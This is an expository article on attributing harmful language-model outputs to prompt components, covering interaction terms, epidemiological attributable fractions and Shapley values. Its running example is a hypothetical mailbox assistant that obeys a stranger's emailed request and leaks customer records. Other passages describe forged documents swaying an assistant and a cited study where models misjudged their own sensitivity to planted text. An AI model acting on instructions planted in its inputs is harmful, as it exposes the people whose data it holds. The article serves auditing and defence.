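# Attributing harmful model outputs to inputs when causes interact

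## What input attribution measures and what it means for causes to interact

Input attribution methods trace a language model's output back to parts of its prompt. In a deployed system, the prompt can include the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, documents from a search tool, earlier turns of the conversation, and results from other software. An attribution method gives each part a number for its contribution to the response. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) lists uses for these numbers such as crediting sources, finding text that a developer could cut, and detecting certain attacks in which an outsider plants text in the prompt.

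People expect more from attribution scores when the response is harmful. Suppose an assistant with access to a company's mailbox sends customer records to a stranger. The developer had instructed it to act on requests in incoming mail, and the stranger had emailed to ask for the records. Someone will ask how much of the outcome came from the instruction and how much from the email. Whether attribution scores can answer this depends on how the instruction and the email interact.

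### From a prompt to a value function

A prompt component is a part of the model's input that an analyst can remove or replace as a unit. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses units such as a block of system instructions, a retrieved passage, a dialogue turn, a tool output or a memory entry. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) allows anything from single tokens (the word fragments a model reads) to sentences and whole concepts. The analyst chooses the unit, and the resulting scores apply to units of that size.

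We can find out what a component does by removing it and seeing what changes. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that 26 existing methods use this idea, and that each is defined by three choices: how to remove a component, which behaviour to measure, and how to summarize the measurements as a score. The first two choices together define a value function, which assigns a number to every subset of the components.

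In this setting, v(S) is usually a harm rate, the share of outputs judged harmful when the prompt includes the components in subset S and leaves out the others. Measuring it is simple but laborious. The investigator builds that prompt, keeping the rest of the text fixed, and samples a batch of outputs because a language model's answers usually vary. A person or another model judges each output, and the process is repeated for the next subset. The empty subset also has to be measured. Naudot and colleagues point out that a language model still responds to an empty string, so they measure this baseline instead of setting it to zero, as the original game theory does. If a model sometimes misbehaves with none of the suspect components present, v(none) is above zero.

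The analyst has to get the counts by running the model, because a model's predictions about its own behavior can be wrong. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) inserted a short misleading statement into a school mathematics problem that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had both solved. The edit changed the answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials for GPT-5.5 and in all ten for Gemini. When asked whether the edit would change their final answer, both models answered that it would not.

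The compute needed to run the model on every subset of components grows quickly. Two components give four subsets, ten give 1,024, and fifteen give 32,768, and each subset is a separate prompt that needs its own batch of outputs. So analysts usually measure a few subsets and build a score from those.

The removal score of a component is the harm rate of the full prompt minus the rate with that one component gone:

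removal score of i = v(all) − v(all except i)

Other names for it are leave-one-out score and ablation score. For n components it takes n + 1 prompts. The addition score starts from the other end, with a prompt that contains none of the components under study, and records the rise when one of them goes in:

addition score of i = v(i) − v(none)

*Explaining by Removing* lists removing a single feature and including a single feature as separate ways of summarising the same value function. Much of the work on language models uses removal. Liaw and colleagues have now greatly reduced the computation this takes for long prompts. If the model's response to partial deletions is smooth enough in a sense they define, their algorithm estimates the effect of removing each token on its own, using a number of model calls that does not grow with the length of the prompt. Each estimate is still for one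 deletion from an otherwise complete prompt.

### Scores in current use

Two studies from 2026 show how far practice can depart from these definitions while still handing out one score per part.

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, looked for the tokens behind harmful generation in six small open models. They paired each harmful request with a harmless version that differed in a few words, such as "book" in place of "bomb", and divided the prompt into quarters by position. Without deleting any tokens, they replaced the model's internal activations for one group of tokens with those from the harmless version, and measured how far the model's next-token prediction moved towards the harmless case. The last quarter of the prompt had by far the largest effect. The set-up may explain part of this, because these models compute the next-token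 prediction from their internal state at the final position, and in several of the published pairs the differing words are at or near the end. The study also measured a shift in a single prediction rather than the rate of harmful outputs.

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, estimate which sentences of a prompt influenced a chosen sentence of the response. They train a small separate network on a model's past prompts and responses, and it makes these estimates without further calls to the model. They describe this as observational attribution and leave causal modelling aside. They compare it with a baseline that removes sentences one at a time. They test the method on ordinary questions and biographies, and leave safety auditing to future work.

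In one example from Rezaee and colleagues, a user asks why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and adds "Explain like I'm five." For one sentence of the answer, their method assigned 0.18 to the question and 0.82 to the request for simplicity. A GPT-4o model, asked to rate the same sentences, assigned 0.70 to the question and 0 to the request. Both sets of scores add up to one, as if each prompt sentence had produced a separate share of the output. Yet the researchers also remark that several prompt sentences often act jointly to trigger an output sentence, and they loosen one of their accuracy measures for that reason.

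Such rescaling is common. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) convert the scores of two methods, one of which approximates removal scores, into fractions of a total. Sengupta and colleagues divide each unit's score by the sum over all units. Dividing by the sum always produces fractions that add up to one, so the result doesn't show that the original scores were portions of a total.

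### Joint causes and redundant causes

Two components, a and b, are enough to see the trouble. Take the mailbox again, and idealise it so that every rate is zero or one. The instruction to act on incoming requests (a) does no harm if no malicious email arrives. The email (b) does no harm if the assistant ignores requests in mail. With both in the prompt, the assistant sends the records every time. These are joint causes, components that produce the harm only together:

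| Components present | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| a only | 0 |
| b only | 0 |
| a and b | 1 |

Removing either a or b takes the harm rate from 1 to 0, so each has a removal score of 1. The two scores sum to 2, although the harm rate rose by only 1. Naudot and colleagues use these same four numbers as a counterexample to prove that removal scores need not add up to the total. The addition scores sum to too little, because neither component raises the rate alone. Both scores are 0, which leaves the whole rise unattributed.

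Now suppose that the assistant obeys any request it finds, and that the prompt contains two emails, each asking for the records. Either would have been enough. These are redundant causes:

| Components present | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| a only | 1 |
| b only | 1 |
| a and b | 1 |

If either email is removed, the other still causes the harmful output, so both removal scores are 0. An auditor who removed components one at a time would clear both emails. Both addition scores are 1, so they again sum to twice the total.

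A harmless newsletter would also get a removal score of 0. To tell whether two components are redundant causes or do nothing, the analyst has to remove both at once and see whether the harm goes away.

*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) measures this for questions about documents, not for harm. The researchers took facts that appear in more than one place in a six-page input, covered one instance with a grey box, and checked whether the model still answered correctly. Across four models, 76 to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct. When the researchers covered every instance they had found, 20 to 53% did. For 41 to 56% of these items, testing one region alone would have suggested that it was unnecessary, although covering all the instances changed the answer. Covering random lines of the same area changed only 4 to 10% of answers. The groups are small, with 25 to 32 items per model, and the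 researchers selected the items for having copies. But in a separate sample of questions about long documents, about one in five had a required fact repeated outside the passage that the benchmark counts as the evidence.

The same researchers also ran a method that fits a linear model to many random deletions. It gave the original passage about a third of the score of a comparable passage without a copy, and all the instances together scored about as much as that uncopied passage. On similar material, single removal gives a copied passage almost no score.

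Sengupta and colleagues score a unit by how much information it adds about the output once the rest of the prompt is known, so their score is closely related to the removal score. They prove that two exact duplicates both receive zero. But they motivate the method with a story about a traveller who gets the same correct directions from two people, and there they want the first speaker to receive the credit and the second almost none. The formula cannot produce that result, since nothing in it favours whoever spoke first. Their result on duplicates also conflicts with another of their propositions, that adding redundant text leaves the scores of the original units unchanged, because adding an exact copy of an informative unit reduces the original's score to zero.

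Joint causes can also mislead in a less visible way, by looking like a single cause. In a study of token groups, Ganguli and Moraffah found that intervening on one token had, at its peak, nearly the same effect as intervening on the whole final quarter of the prompt. They interpreted this as a sign that the relevant information is in one place. But tokens that were joint causes would produce the same result, because removing any one of them has as much effect as removing them all.

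It helps to measure both addition and removal, as Trinh and colleagues do when they grade attribution methods. They take the top-ranked segments of a context and calculate what fraction of the full context's benefit to accuracy the segments recover alone (an addition score divided by the total) and what fraction is lost without them (a removal score divided by the total). In one of their tests, on Llama 3 8B, the top segment chosen by one method recovered 46% of the benefit alone, but removing it lost only 6%, which is close to the pattern of redundant causes. Trinh and colleagues then combine the two fractions by taking the square root of their product. In both tables above, a single component would score zero on this measure because one of its two fractions is zero, while the pair would score 1.

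### How far the scores miss the total

The errors in the two tables look like different failures. They are one quantity with its sign reversed. Write T for the total rise in harm rate:

T = v(ab) − v(none)

The removal scores are v(ab) − v(b) for component a and v(ab) − v(a) for component b. Add them and subtract the total:

[v(ab) − v(b)] + [v(ab) − v(a)] − [v(ab) − v(none)] = v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(none)

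The right-hand side, I, is the interaction term for a and b. It equals the value of the pair minus the baseline and minus what each component adds to the baseline on its own. The removal scores add up to the total plus I.

The addition scores are v(a) − v(none) and v(b) − v(none). Subtract both from the total:

[v(ab) − v(none)] − [v(a) − v(none)] − [v(b) − v(none)] = v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(none)

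So the addition scores fall short of the total by the same I. For joint causes, I = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the removal scores overshoot the total by 1 and the addition scores undershoot it by 1. For redundant causes, I = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so the removal scores undershoot by 1 and the addition scores overshoot by 1.

The same term, I, is also the difference between a single component's removal and addition scores. The removal score of a is its effect when b is present, and the addition score is its effect when b is absent. Subtracting the second from the first gives v(ab) − v(b) − v(a) + v(none), which is I. Two causes interact when the effect of one on the harm rate depends on whether the other is present. The calculation for b also gives I, so the dependence is equal in both directions, and the four rates give no basis for assigning I to a rather than to b.

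Real rates will seldom be zeros and ones, but the identity holds for any four numbers. Suppose the rates are 0.02 with neither component, 0.10 with a, 0.05 with b and 0.60 with both. The total rise is 0.58. The removal scores are 0.55 and 0.50, which sum to 1.05. The addition scores are 0.08 and 0.03, which sum to 0.11. The first sum is 0.47 above the total rise and the second is 0.47 below it, so 0.47 of the rise comes from the combination. Rescaling the removal scores to add up to one would give 52% for a and 48% for b, without showing that either component alone was almost harmless.

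Two components can interact in this sense without affecting each other inside the model. Suppose a and b each trigger the harm half the time, independently. The harm rate is 0 with neither present, 0.5 with either one alone, and 0.75 with both, because both triggers fire in a quarter of cases but produce only one harmful output. The interaction term is −0.25. This partial redundancy appears whenever two independent triggers can each produce the same harm.

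If I is zero, removal and addition give each component the same score, and the two components' scores sum to the total. An analyst can't tell whether I is zero from removal scores alone, which leave out v(none), or from addition scores alone, which leave out v(ab). Calculating I requires all four rates, v(ab), v(a), v(b) and v(none). With more components, the number of possible interactions grows with the number of subsets.

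Knowing I does not determine how to divide the harm between the components. In the mailbox case, removal attributes all of the harm to the developer's instruction and also all of it to the stranger's email, while addition attributes none to either. The Shapley value, which averages a component's effect over all orders of adding the components, attributes half to each. All three results come from the same four harm rates, so running the model again on these prompts would not show which of them, if any, is a component's share.

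## The view that causal shares need not sum to one

Epidemiologists faced this problem in studying disease long before anyone scored prompts, and many accept removal scores that add up to more than the total. Each score counts the cases that removing one cause would prevent. If removing either of two causes would have prevented a case, the case belongs in both counts.

### The attributable fraction

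The attributable fraction of a cause is the share of cases that would not have occurred without it. Epidemiologists call a suspected cause, such as smoking, an exposure. Among people with the exposure, the fraction depends on R1, their risk of disease, and R0, the risk that the same people would have had without it:

attributable fraction among the exposed = (R1 − R0) / R1

An exposure that triples the risk therefore has an attributable fraction of two thirds. In a whole population, some people never had the exposure. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, compares the average risk of everyone with the risk of the unexposed:

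population attributable fraction = [P(D) − P(D | unexposed)] / P(D)

Here P(D) is the probability of disease over a set period. If the two groups are otherwise alike, this fraction equals the share of cases that had the exposure multiplied by the corresponding fraction among the exposed. Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, uses this product but miscalculates it, reporting 80% instead of 20% for an exposure that triples the risk and occurs in 30% of cases.

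The fractions of cases attributable to two causes can overlap. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) uses hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer to show this. Each year there is 1 case per 100,000 people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke, and 12 among those who do both. If the people who do both had not smoked, their rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of their 12 cases, or 75%. If they had not drunk, their rate would have been 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%. The two fractions add up to 142% because the cases that required both smoking and alcohol are counted in each.

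### Why a case counts in full towards each cause

The reasoning rests on a model of causes that Rothman published in 1976. A sufficient cause is a set of conditions, called component causes, that together make the outcome inevitable but would not if any one were missing. In Rothman and Greenland's example, an electric light needs power, sound wiring and a working bulb as well as the switch, but people think of the switch as the cause because it is usually the last thing to change. A disease usually has several sufficient causes, which epidemiologists draw as pies with the component causes as slices. The same component cause can appear in more than one pie.

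In another of their examples, a head injury damages someone's balance, and years later the person slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. The wrong shoes and a missing handrail may have played a part too. If all four factors completed one sufficient cause, and no other sufficient cause was about to be completed, the hip would not have broken had any one of them been absent. The case therefore counts in full towards the head injury, the ice, the shoes and the missing handrail, rather than as a quarter of a case towards each.

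Rothman and Greenland conclude that the sum of attributable fractions has no upper limit, because a case can count towards each of its causes. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* cites Rowe, Powell and Flanders (2004) for the argument that the total can exceed 100% because several risk factors can contribute to a disease.

If the fractions overlap, subtracting the other causes' shares from 100% does not give the share of the remaining cause. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Some critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other factors already accounted for most cancers, leaving much less than 40%. Rothman and Greenland reject this reply, whatever the merits of the 40% estimate, because a worker's cancer can be due to both asbestos and cigarettes.

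Our World in Data's *Why isn’t it possible to sum up the death toll* (2023) uses five imaginary deaths to show how causes can overlap. Removing hepatitis C would have prevented three of them (60%), removing smoking would also have prevented three (60%), and removing both would have prevented four (80%). The combined figure has to be calculated separately, because adding the first two percentages does not give it.

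### Causes that have no separate amounts

Several writers argue that better accounting cannot remove the overlap, because interacting causes have no true individual shares to find. Rothman and Greenland discuss yellow shanks, a trait of certain fowl that requires both particular genes and a diet of yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer keeps only that strain, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, and concludes that the trait is due to diet. Every bird with yellow shanks needed both causes, so the fraction attributable to each is 100%. Rothman and Greenland see no reasonable way to allocate shares of the trait between genes and diet.

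The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the general argument in 1974. If two people build a wall by laying bricks side by side, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each one laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, there is nothing comparable to count. Lewontin was criticising the use of statistics on variation to divide traits between heredity and environment. Those statistics describe how much individuals differ in a particular population under its current conditions, and do not divide up the causes of any individual's trait.

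Krieger traces the same confusion through public health and retells a parable that the biologist Lancelot Hogben published in 1933. In a city under siege, nearly all the children are stunted for lack of vitamins. One biochemist has a private stock of vitamins and feeds it to his own four children. Statisticians find that diet explains far less than 1% of the variation in children's weight and conclude that ending the siege would do little good. Diet explains so little of the variation because almost every child lacks vitamins.

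Forcing the shares to add up can also hide the overlap even from people who know about it. Krieger describes how Richard Doll and Richard Peto warned in 1981 against a neat balance sheet of cancer causes adding up to 100%, and then printed a table whose best estimates summed to 97%. When Peto published nearly the same figures in 1985, he added a row giving the total as "200 or more" and explained in a note that the listed figures came to about 100 only by coincidence.

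Krieger goes too far, though, in writing that the fractions for separate causes must sum to more than 100%. An attributable fraction counts only cases that would not have occurred without the cause, so the two redundant emails in the mailbox each have a fraction of zero, and the sum is zero. The sum does exceed 100% if we instead count each case towards every cause that played a part in it, provided that every case has at least one listed cause and some have two.

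### Asbestos and smoking

The best-known real example comes from Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman (1979), who followed 12,051 American insulation workers with long exposure to asbestos. They compared these men with about 74,000 other blue-collar workers. The usually quoted death rates from lung cancer are:

| Exposure | Deaths per 100,000 man-years |
|---|---|
| neither | 11.3 |
| asbestos only | 58.4 |
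| smoking only | 122.6 |
| both | 601.6 |

VCU's *Age Standardized Lung Cancer Death Rates for Cigarette Smoking* reproduces a 1984 medical journal's copy of the table, which rounds the rates to 11, 58, 123 and 602. *Interaction Between Tobacco Smoking and Occupational Exposures* (Steenland and Thun, 1986) gives the same 11.3 and 58.4, but 120.2 for smoking only and 590.3 for both. All three versions give the same attributable fractions to the nearest whole percent.

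Assuming that the differences between the groups are causal, the rate among men with both exposures would have been 58.4 without smoking. The fraction attributable to smoking is therefore (601.6 − 58.4) / 601.6, or 90%. Without asbestos, the rate would have been 122.6, so the fraction attributable to asbestos is 80%. The two fractions sum to 170%. Removing both exposures would have prevented 98% of the deaths.

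We can work out when this happens in general. With v(a) and v(b) for the two single-exposure rates and v(ab) for the joint rate, the two fractions add up to

[v(ab) − v(b)] / v(ab) + [v(ab) − v(a)] / v(ab) = 2 − [v(a) + v(b)] / v(ab)

The fractions sum to more than one exactly when v(ab) is greater than v(a) + v(b). The asbestos study meets this condition, with a joint rate of 601.6 and single rates that sum to 181.0. The condition is a little stricter than requiring a positive interaction term I, because I = v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(none) must be larger than the baseline rate v(none).

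*Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk*, a 2015 meta-analysis of 17 studies, includes results where the causal shares sum to less than one and results where they sum to more. In the cohort studies, the pooled risks were 2.72 times the baseline for asbestos, 6.42 times for smoking and 8.90 times for both. The interaction term is 0.76 on this scale, which is positive but below the baseline of 1, so the shares of 28% for asbestos and 69% for smoking add up to 97%. In the case-control studies, the pooled figures were 1.70, 5.65 and 8.70, which give shares of about 35% and 80%, or just over 115% in total.

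These overlaps are much smaller than the one in the 1979 study, where one of the four rates was also very uncertain. Steenland and Thun point out that the rate for nonsmoking asbestos workers rests on only four deaths, and they give it a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.3 times the baseline. Smoking's fraction among men with both exposures would be 97% at the low end and 75% at the high end. Even at the high end, the two fractions would sum to about 155%.

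The overlap can also change with the severity of the exposure. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* (Klebe, Leigh and colleagues, 2019) reviews a later study of insulators. Among men without asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), the risks were 3.6 times the baseline for asbestos, 10.3 for smoking and 14.4 for both, and the fractions sum to about 103%. Among men with asbestosis, the risks were 7.4, 10.3 and 36.8 times the baseline, and the fractions sum to 152%.

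### Excess cases and etiologic cases

So far, "attributable" has meant that a case would not have occurred without the exposure. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, call these excess cases and distinguish them from etiologic cases, in which the exposure helped cause the disease. Every excess case is etiologic, but some etiologic cases would have occurred anyway, by another route or at a later time.

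In one of their examples, a machine gun kills a soldier ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. His death is an etiologic case for machine-gun fire because the gunfire caused it. If the shell would have killed him anyway, his death is not an excess case for any period that includes the explosion, because removing the machine gun would not have changed the number of deaths by the end of that period.

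Rates can show the number of excess cases but not the number of etiologic cases. Greenland and Robins imagine a group of military personnel with 24 cases of leukaemia in the 20 years after exposure to radiation from a nuclear test. A perfect comparison group shows that 18 cases would have occurred without the radiation. The excess fraction is therefore 6/24, or 25%.

The radiation may have caused every leukaemia to appear five years early. Six cases that would have appeared just after the 20-year period then fell inside it, and the other 18 also came sooner. The radiation would have played a part in all 24, making the etiologic fraction 100%. Alternatively, the radiation may have caused mutations in six people and had no effect on the other 18, making the etiologic fraction 25%. Both explanations predict the same case counts, with radiation and without it, so a larger study of the same kind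 could not distinguish them. Greenland and Robins conclude that estimating the etiologic fraction requires strong assumptions about the biology. Without those assumptions, the excess fraction is only a lower bound on the etiologic fraction.

Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, show that rates also don't determine how many cases needed two causes together. Suppose one person falls ill with either of two exposures and a second person only with both. Each exposure alone makes one of them ill, and the two together make both ill, the first person from redundant causes and the second from joint causes. The rates would be the same if the first person reacted only to one exposure and the second only to the other, but then neither case would have joint or redundant causes.

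The interaction term is zero in both versions, because 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0. It measures the balance between joint and redundant cases, so zero can mean that the two cancel out.

### A prompt as a population

To apply this to a language model, we can treat the outputs sampled from one prompt as a population. Each output is an individual and each harmful output is a case. Every individual has had every exposure, because all the outputs came from the full prompt. The population formula and the formula for the exposed therefore give the same number, which is the removal score divided by the harm rate of the full prompt:

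attributable fraction of i = [v(all) − v(all except i)] / v(all)

At the earlier rates of 0.02 with neither component, 0.10 with a alone, 0.05 with b alone and 0.60 with both, about 60 out of 100 outputs from the full prompt are harmful. Removing a would leave about 5 harmful outputs, so its attributable fraction is 92%. Removing b would leave about 10, so its fraction is 83%. Removing both would leave 2, for a combined fraction of 97%. An epidemiologist would report all three numbers without rescaling the first two to sum to one.

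Someone investigating a prompt can estimate R0 by sampling again from the same prompt with one component removed. Epidemiologists usually have to estimate it from other people, who may differ in age, diet or much else.

The fractions apply to a particular prompt. Greenland and Robins make the same point about disease using phenylketonuria, a genetic condition that causes severe intellectual disability only if the diet contains enough phenylalanine, an amino acid. In a population that eats very little phenylalanine, the fraction attributable to the gene approaches zero. Similarly, the instruction to act on incoming mail has an attributable fraction of 100% in the mailbox with the malicious email, but if such email never arrives, there is no harm to attribute.

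Hogben's siege shows the risk of working from logs instead of experiments. A developer's instruction that appears in every logged prompt cannot explain why some outputs were harmful and others were not, but it may still be a cause of every harmful one.

The distinction between excess and etiologic cases also applies here. When two emails are redundant, neither is responsible for any excess cases. But the assistant may have opened the first email, sent the records and never reached the second. Harm rates would be the same if it had acted on the second email instead, so an investigator needs evidence about the process, such as a log of the messages it opened, to find out which one it acted on. In runs with many steps, the number of excess cases also depends on when the investigator stops counting. An email may cause a leak at step 3 that would otherwise have happened at step 50, and this is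 an excess case only if the investigator stops counting before step 50.

Single outputs raise a further difficulty. Suppose the 37th output was harmful, and we want to know whether it would have been harmless without the email. We could rerun the model without the email, using the same random numbers. But the result might depend on the sampling procedure. Two procedures can give the same output probabilities for each prompt, and therefore the same harm rates, but match outputs across the two prompts differently.

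### Ranking causes and splitting a cost

Overlapping fractions are harder to use when someone has to decide which cause matters most or who should pay. Fuchs and Berger (2004), in *Quantifying The Proportion Of Cases Attributable To An Exposure*, object that attributable fractions do not represent the proportion of cases that each exposure caused. They also note that the separate fractions generally add up to more than the fraction for all the exposures together, and they discuss other measures.

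With only two causes, the overlap does not affect the ranking. The two removal scores differ by v(a) − v(b), and so do the two addition scores. In the 1979 study, smoking ranks above asbestos on both scores.

With three components, the one with the largest attributable fraction can have the smallest effect when added to an empty prompt. Suppose a prompt contains two malicious emails and a careless instruction. Without the instruction, the harm rate is 0.8 with either or both emails. The instruction adds 0.1 whatever else is in the prompt, so the full rate is 0.9. Removing one email leaves the rate unchanged, so each email has an attributable fraction of zero, while the instruction has 11%. A developer who started with the largest fraction would remove the instruction, and eight-ninths of the harmful outputs would remain.

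Defenders of attributable fractions can reply that the developer should compare interventions rather than causes. Levine argues that a high fraction does not make an exposure a priority until someone can name an intervention that would remove its effect and say what else that intervention would change. A filter that blocks requests from outside senders would remove both emails, and its attributable fraction is 0.8/0.9, or 89%.

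Krieger likewise recommends comparing the effects of specific changes, without requiring them to sum to 100%. One of Krieger's examples is a study estimating that a minimum wage of $15 an hour in New York City could have prevented 2,800 to 5,500 premature deaths. This approach works well for someone choosing what to change, provided they have measured the right combinations.

The reply is less useful to someone who has to divide a cost after the harm has happened. Greenland and Robins consider a rule under which each responsible party pays a victim the attributable fraction of the loss. If a man with both exposures lost $1 million, then at the 1979 rates the party responsible for smoking would pay $903,000 and the party responsible for asbestos would pay $796,000, so he would receive about $1.7 million.

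To avoid this, Greenland and Robins separate the cases attributable to only one exposure from those attributable to both. If smoking and asbestos were never redundant causes of the same death, then among men with both exposures, 8% of deaths are attributable to asbestos but not smoking, 19% to smoking but not asbestos, 72% to both and 2% to neither (the figures sum to 101% because of rounding). Each party pays for the cases attributable to its exposure alone. One party also pays for a proportion P of the shared 72%, and the other pays for the rest. The asbestos party would owe between about $78,000 and $796,000, depending on P, but the two payments would always total about $981,000.

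The death rates do not determine P. Klebe and colleagues also hold that the part of the risk due to the combination cannot be divided between asbestos and smoking. Some epidemiologists average the fractions over every order in which one could remove the exposures, which amounts to setting P at one half in this example. Greenland and Robins call the choice of P a legal problem, not a scientific one. They report that courts at the time usually made the asbestos party pay smokers' full compensation. They write that both exposures were necessary for the shared cases and in that sense equally responsible, but that this does not mean the two parties should pay equal amounts.

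## The view that a rule can divide the total

Greenland and Robins left it to the courts to divide the deaths that required both smoking and asbestos. Defenders of the Shapley value think a few plausible requirements settle the division. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 as a way for players in a cooperative game to share what they earn together. Here, the prompt's components are the players, and the rise in harm rate replaces the earnings.

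*Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (Moehle, Boyd and Ang, 2021) makes a full case for using the Shapley value in finance. It aims to credit an investment fund's results to the features of its strategy, for instance to set bonuses, and requires the credits plus a baseline to add up to the actual result. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, motivates the value with a case of joint causes in which a group cannot pay every member a full removal score. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) argues that the value is also better than removal-style measures of impact when several parties contribute to a good cause.

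### Four requirements and one formula

One way to make the shares add up is to add the components in a fixed order and record each rise. In the mailbox with two redundant emails, the first email added raises the harm rate by 1 and the other by 0. The total is right, but the credit depends on which email the analyst happened to add first. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging over every possible order:

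Shapley value of i = sum over all subsets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of components and |S| is the number in S. The fraction is the share of the n! possible orders in which the components before i are exactly those in S. With three components, i comes first in a third of the orders and last in a third. Each of the other two components is the only one before i in a sixth of the orders.

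Shapley proved that this is the only formula that meets four requirements, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the total rise, v(all) − v(none).
- Symmetry: two components that make the same difference to every subset of the others receive the same value.
- Null player: a component that never changes the harm rate receives zero.
- Additivity: if an analyst adds two value functions together, each component's value for the sum is the sum of its two separate values. For example, if every harmful output is either a leak or an insult, a component's value for harm is its value for leaks plus its value for insults.

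Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists only three axioms, because Shapley's original version combined efficiency with the null player condition.

Dropping any one of the four lets in other rules:

| Rule | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| removal scores | no | yes | yes | yes |
| rises in one fixed order | yes | no | yes | yes |
| the same share for every component | yes | yes | no | yes |
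| removal scores rescaled to the total | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Shapley value | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Rescaling also breaks down for the two redundant emails, because both removal scores are zero.

Additivity is the least obvious of the four axioms, since it concerns several value functions at once and an investigator usually has only one. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms still single out the Shapley value if they hold only for the functions obtained by restricting the investigator's value function to subsets of the players, and for sums and differences of these. A theorem Young proved in 1985, which Moehle and colleagues rely on, replaces additivity and the null player condition with monotonicity, which requires that a component's share not fall if its effect stays the same or rises in every context. Together with efficiency and symmetry, monotonicity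 also leaves only the Shapley value.

### What averaging does to the two mailboxes

Two components have only two orders, so the formula becomes short:

Shapley value of a = ½ [v(a) − v(none)] + ½ [v(ab) − v(b)]

The first bracket is the addition score and the second is the removal score. The Shapley value is their midpoint. Joint causes have an addition score of 0 and a removal score of 1, and redundant causes have the reverse, so every component in both mailboxes receives one half. Moehle and colleagues think this matches intuition in both cases.

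At the earlier rates of 0.02 with neither component, 0.10 with a, 0.05 with b and 0.60 with both, averaging gives a share of 0.315 for a and 0.265 for b. These shares add up to the total rise of 0.58 because the removal scores together exceed that total by exactly as much as the addition scores together fall short of it.

Avoiding double counting matters most when money is at stake. Under the attributable-fraction rule, the worker who lost $1 million to lung cancer would have collected about $1.7 million. With Shapley values, the party responsible for smoking would pay about $544,000 and the asbestos party about $437,000, for a total of $981,000. The rest of the loss is attributed to the baseline risk.

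Defenders also like that the Shapley value takes every context into account. Suppose an assistant releases customer records when at least two of three documents vouch for the person asking, and all three documents are forged. Removing one forgery changes nothing, because two remain, and adding one to an empty prompt also changes nothing. Every removal and addition score is therefore zero, although the three documents together raise the harm rate from 0 to 1. But adding a document raises the harm rate from 0 to 1 when exactly one other is already present. This happens in a third of the orders in which the documents can be added, so each document has a Shapley value of 1/3.

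A component that prevents harm can also look useless when it is scored only by adding it alone to a baseline. Moehle and colleagues simulated an investment strategy with seven features, one of which was a limit on risk. Adding the limit alone to a low-risk baseline portfolio made no difference, so its addition score didn't reflect its role in reducing risk. The same would happen to a warning in a prompt. Suppose a malicious email produces harm at a rate of 0.8 alone and 0.2 alongside a warning, and there is no harm without the email. The warning's addition score is 0 and its removal score is −0.6. Its Shapley value is −0.3 and the email's is 0.5, which add up to the observed 0.2.

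The Shapley value also corrects the ranking that misled the developer earlier, in the prompt with two malicious emails and a careless instruction. The attributable fractions were 11% for the instruction and zero for each email, while the Shapley values are 0.1 for the instruction and 0.4 for each email. But deleting just one email would still prevent nothing, so 0.4 does not measure the benefit of deleting one.

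### Interaction terms and equal splitting

The interaction term I for a pair extends to any number of components. For a subset S, add and subtract the values of all its subsets T, including S itself and the empty set:

d(S) = sum over T in S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

For a single component this gives v(a) − v(none), the addition score. For a pair it gives I. For three components it gives

d(abc) = v(abc) − v(ab) − v(ac) − v(bc) + v(a) + v(b) + v(c) − v(none)

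Each term is the part of a subset's value that its smaller subsets do not account for. The terms for all the subsets of S, including the baseline as the term for the empty set, add up to v(S). Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends.

The Shapley value divides each term equally among its members:

Shapley value of i = sum over all subsets S containing i of d(S) / |S|

Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, illustrate this with the phrase "raining cats and dogs". If a model recognises the idiom only when all four words are present, each word receives a quarter of the effect.

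None of the three forged documents causes harm alone, so the single terms are 0. Each of the three pairs has a term of 1. These add up to 3, but the harm rate with all three documents is 1, so the triple's term must be −2. Each term is split equally among its documents. Each document belongs to two pairs and the triple, so it receives ½ + ½ − ⅔ = ⅓.

This formula also shows why the axioms allow only one way to divide the total. If a value function equals some number d when every member of S is present and zero otherwise, components outside S never change its value, so they receive zero. The members of S are interchangeable, so by symmetry they receive equal shares, and by efficiency those shares add up to d. Apart from the baseline, every value function is a sum of such functions, one for each interaction term, so additivity requires the analyst to add each component's shares across the terms.

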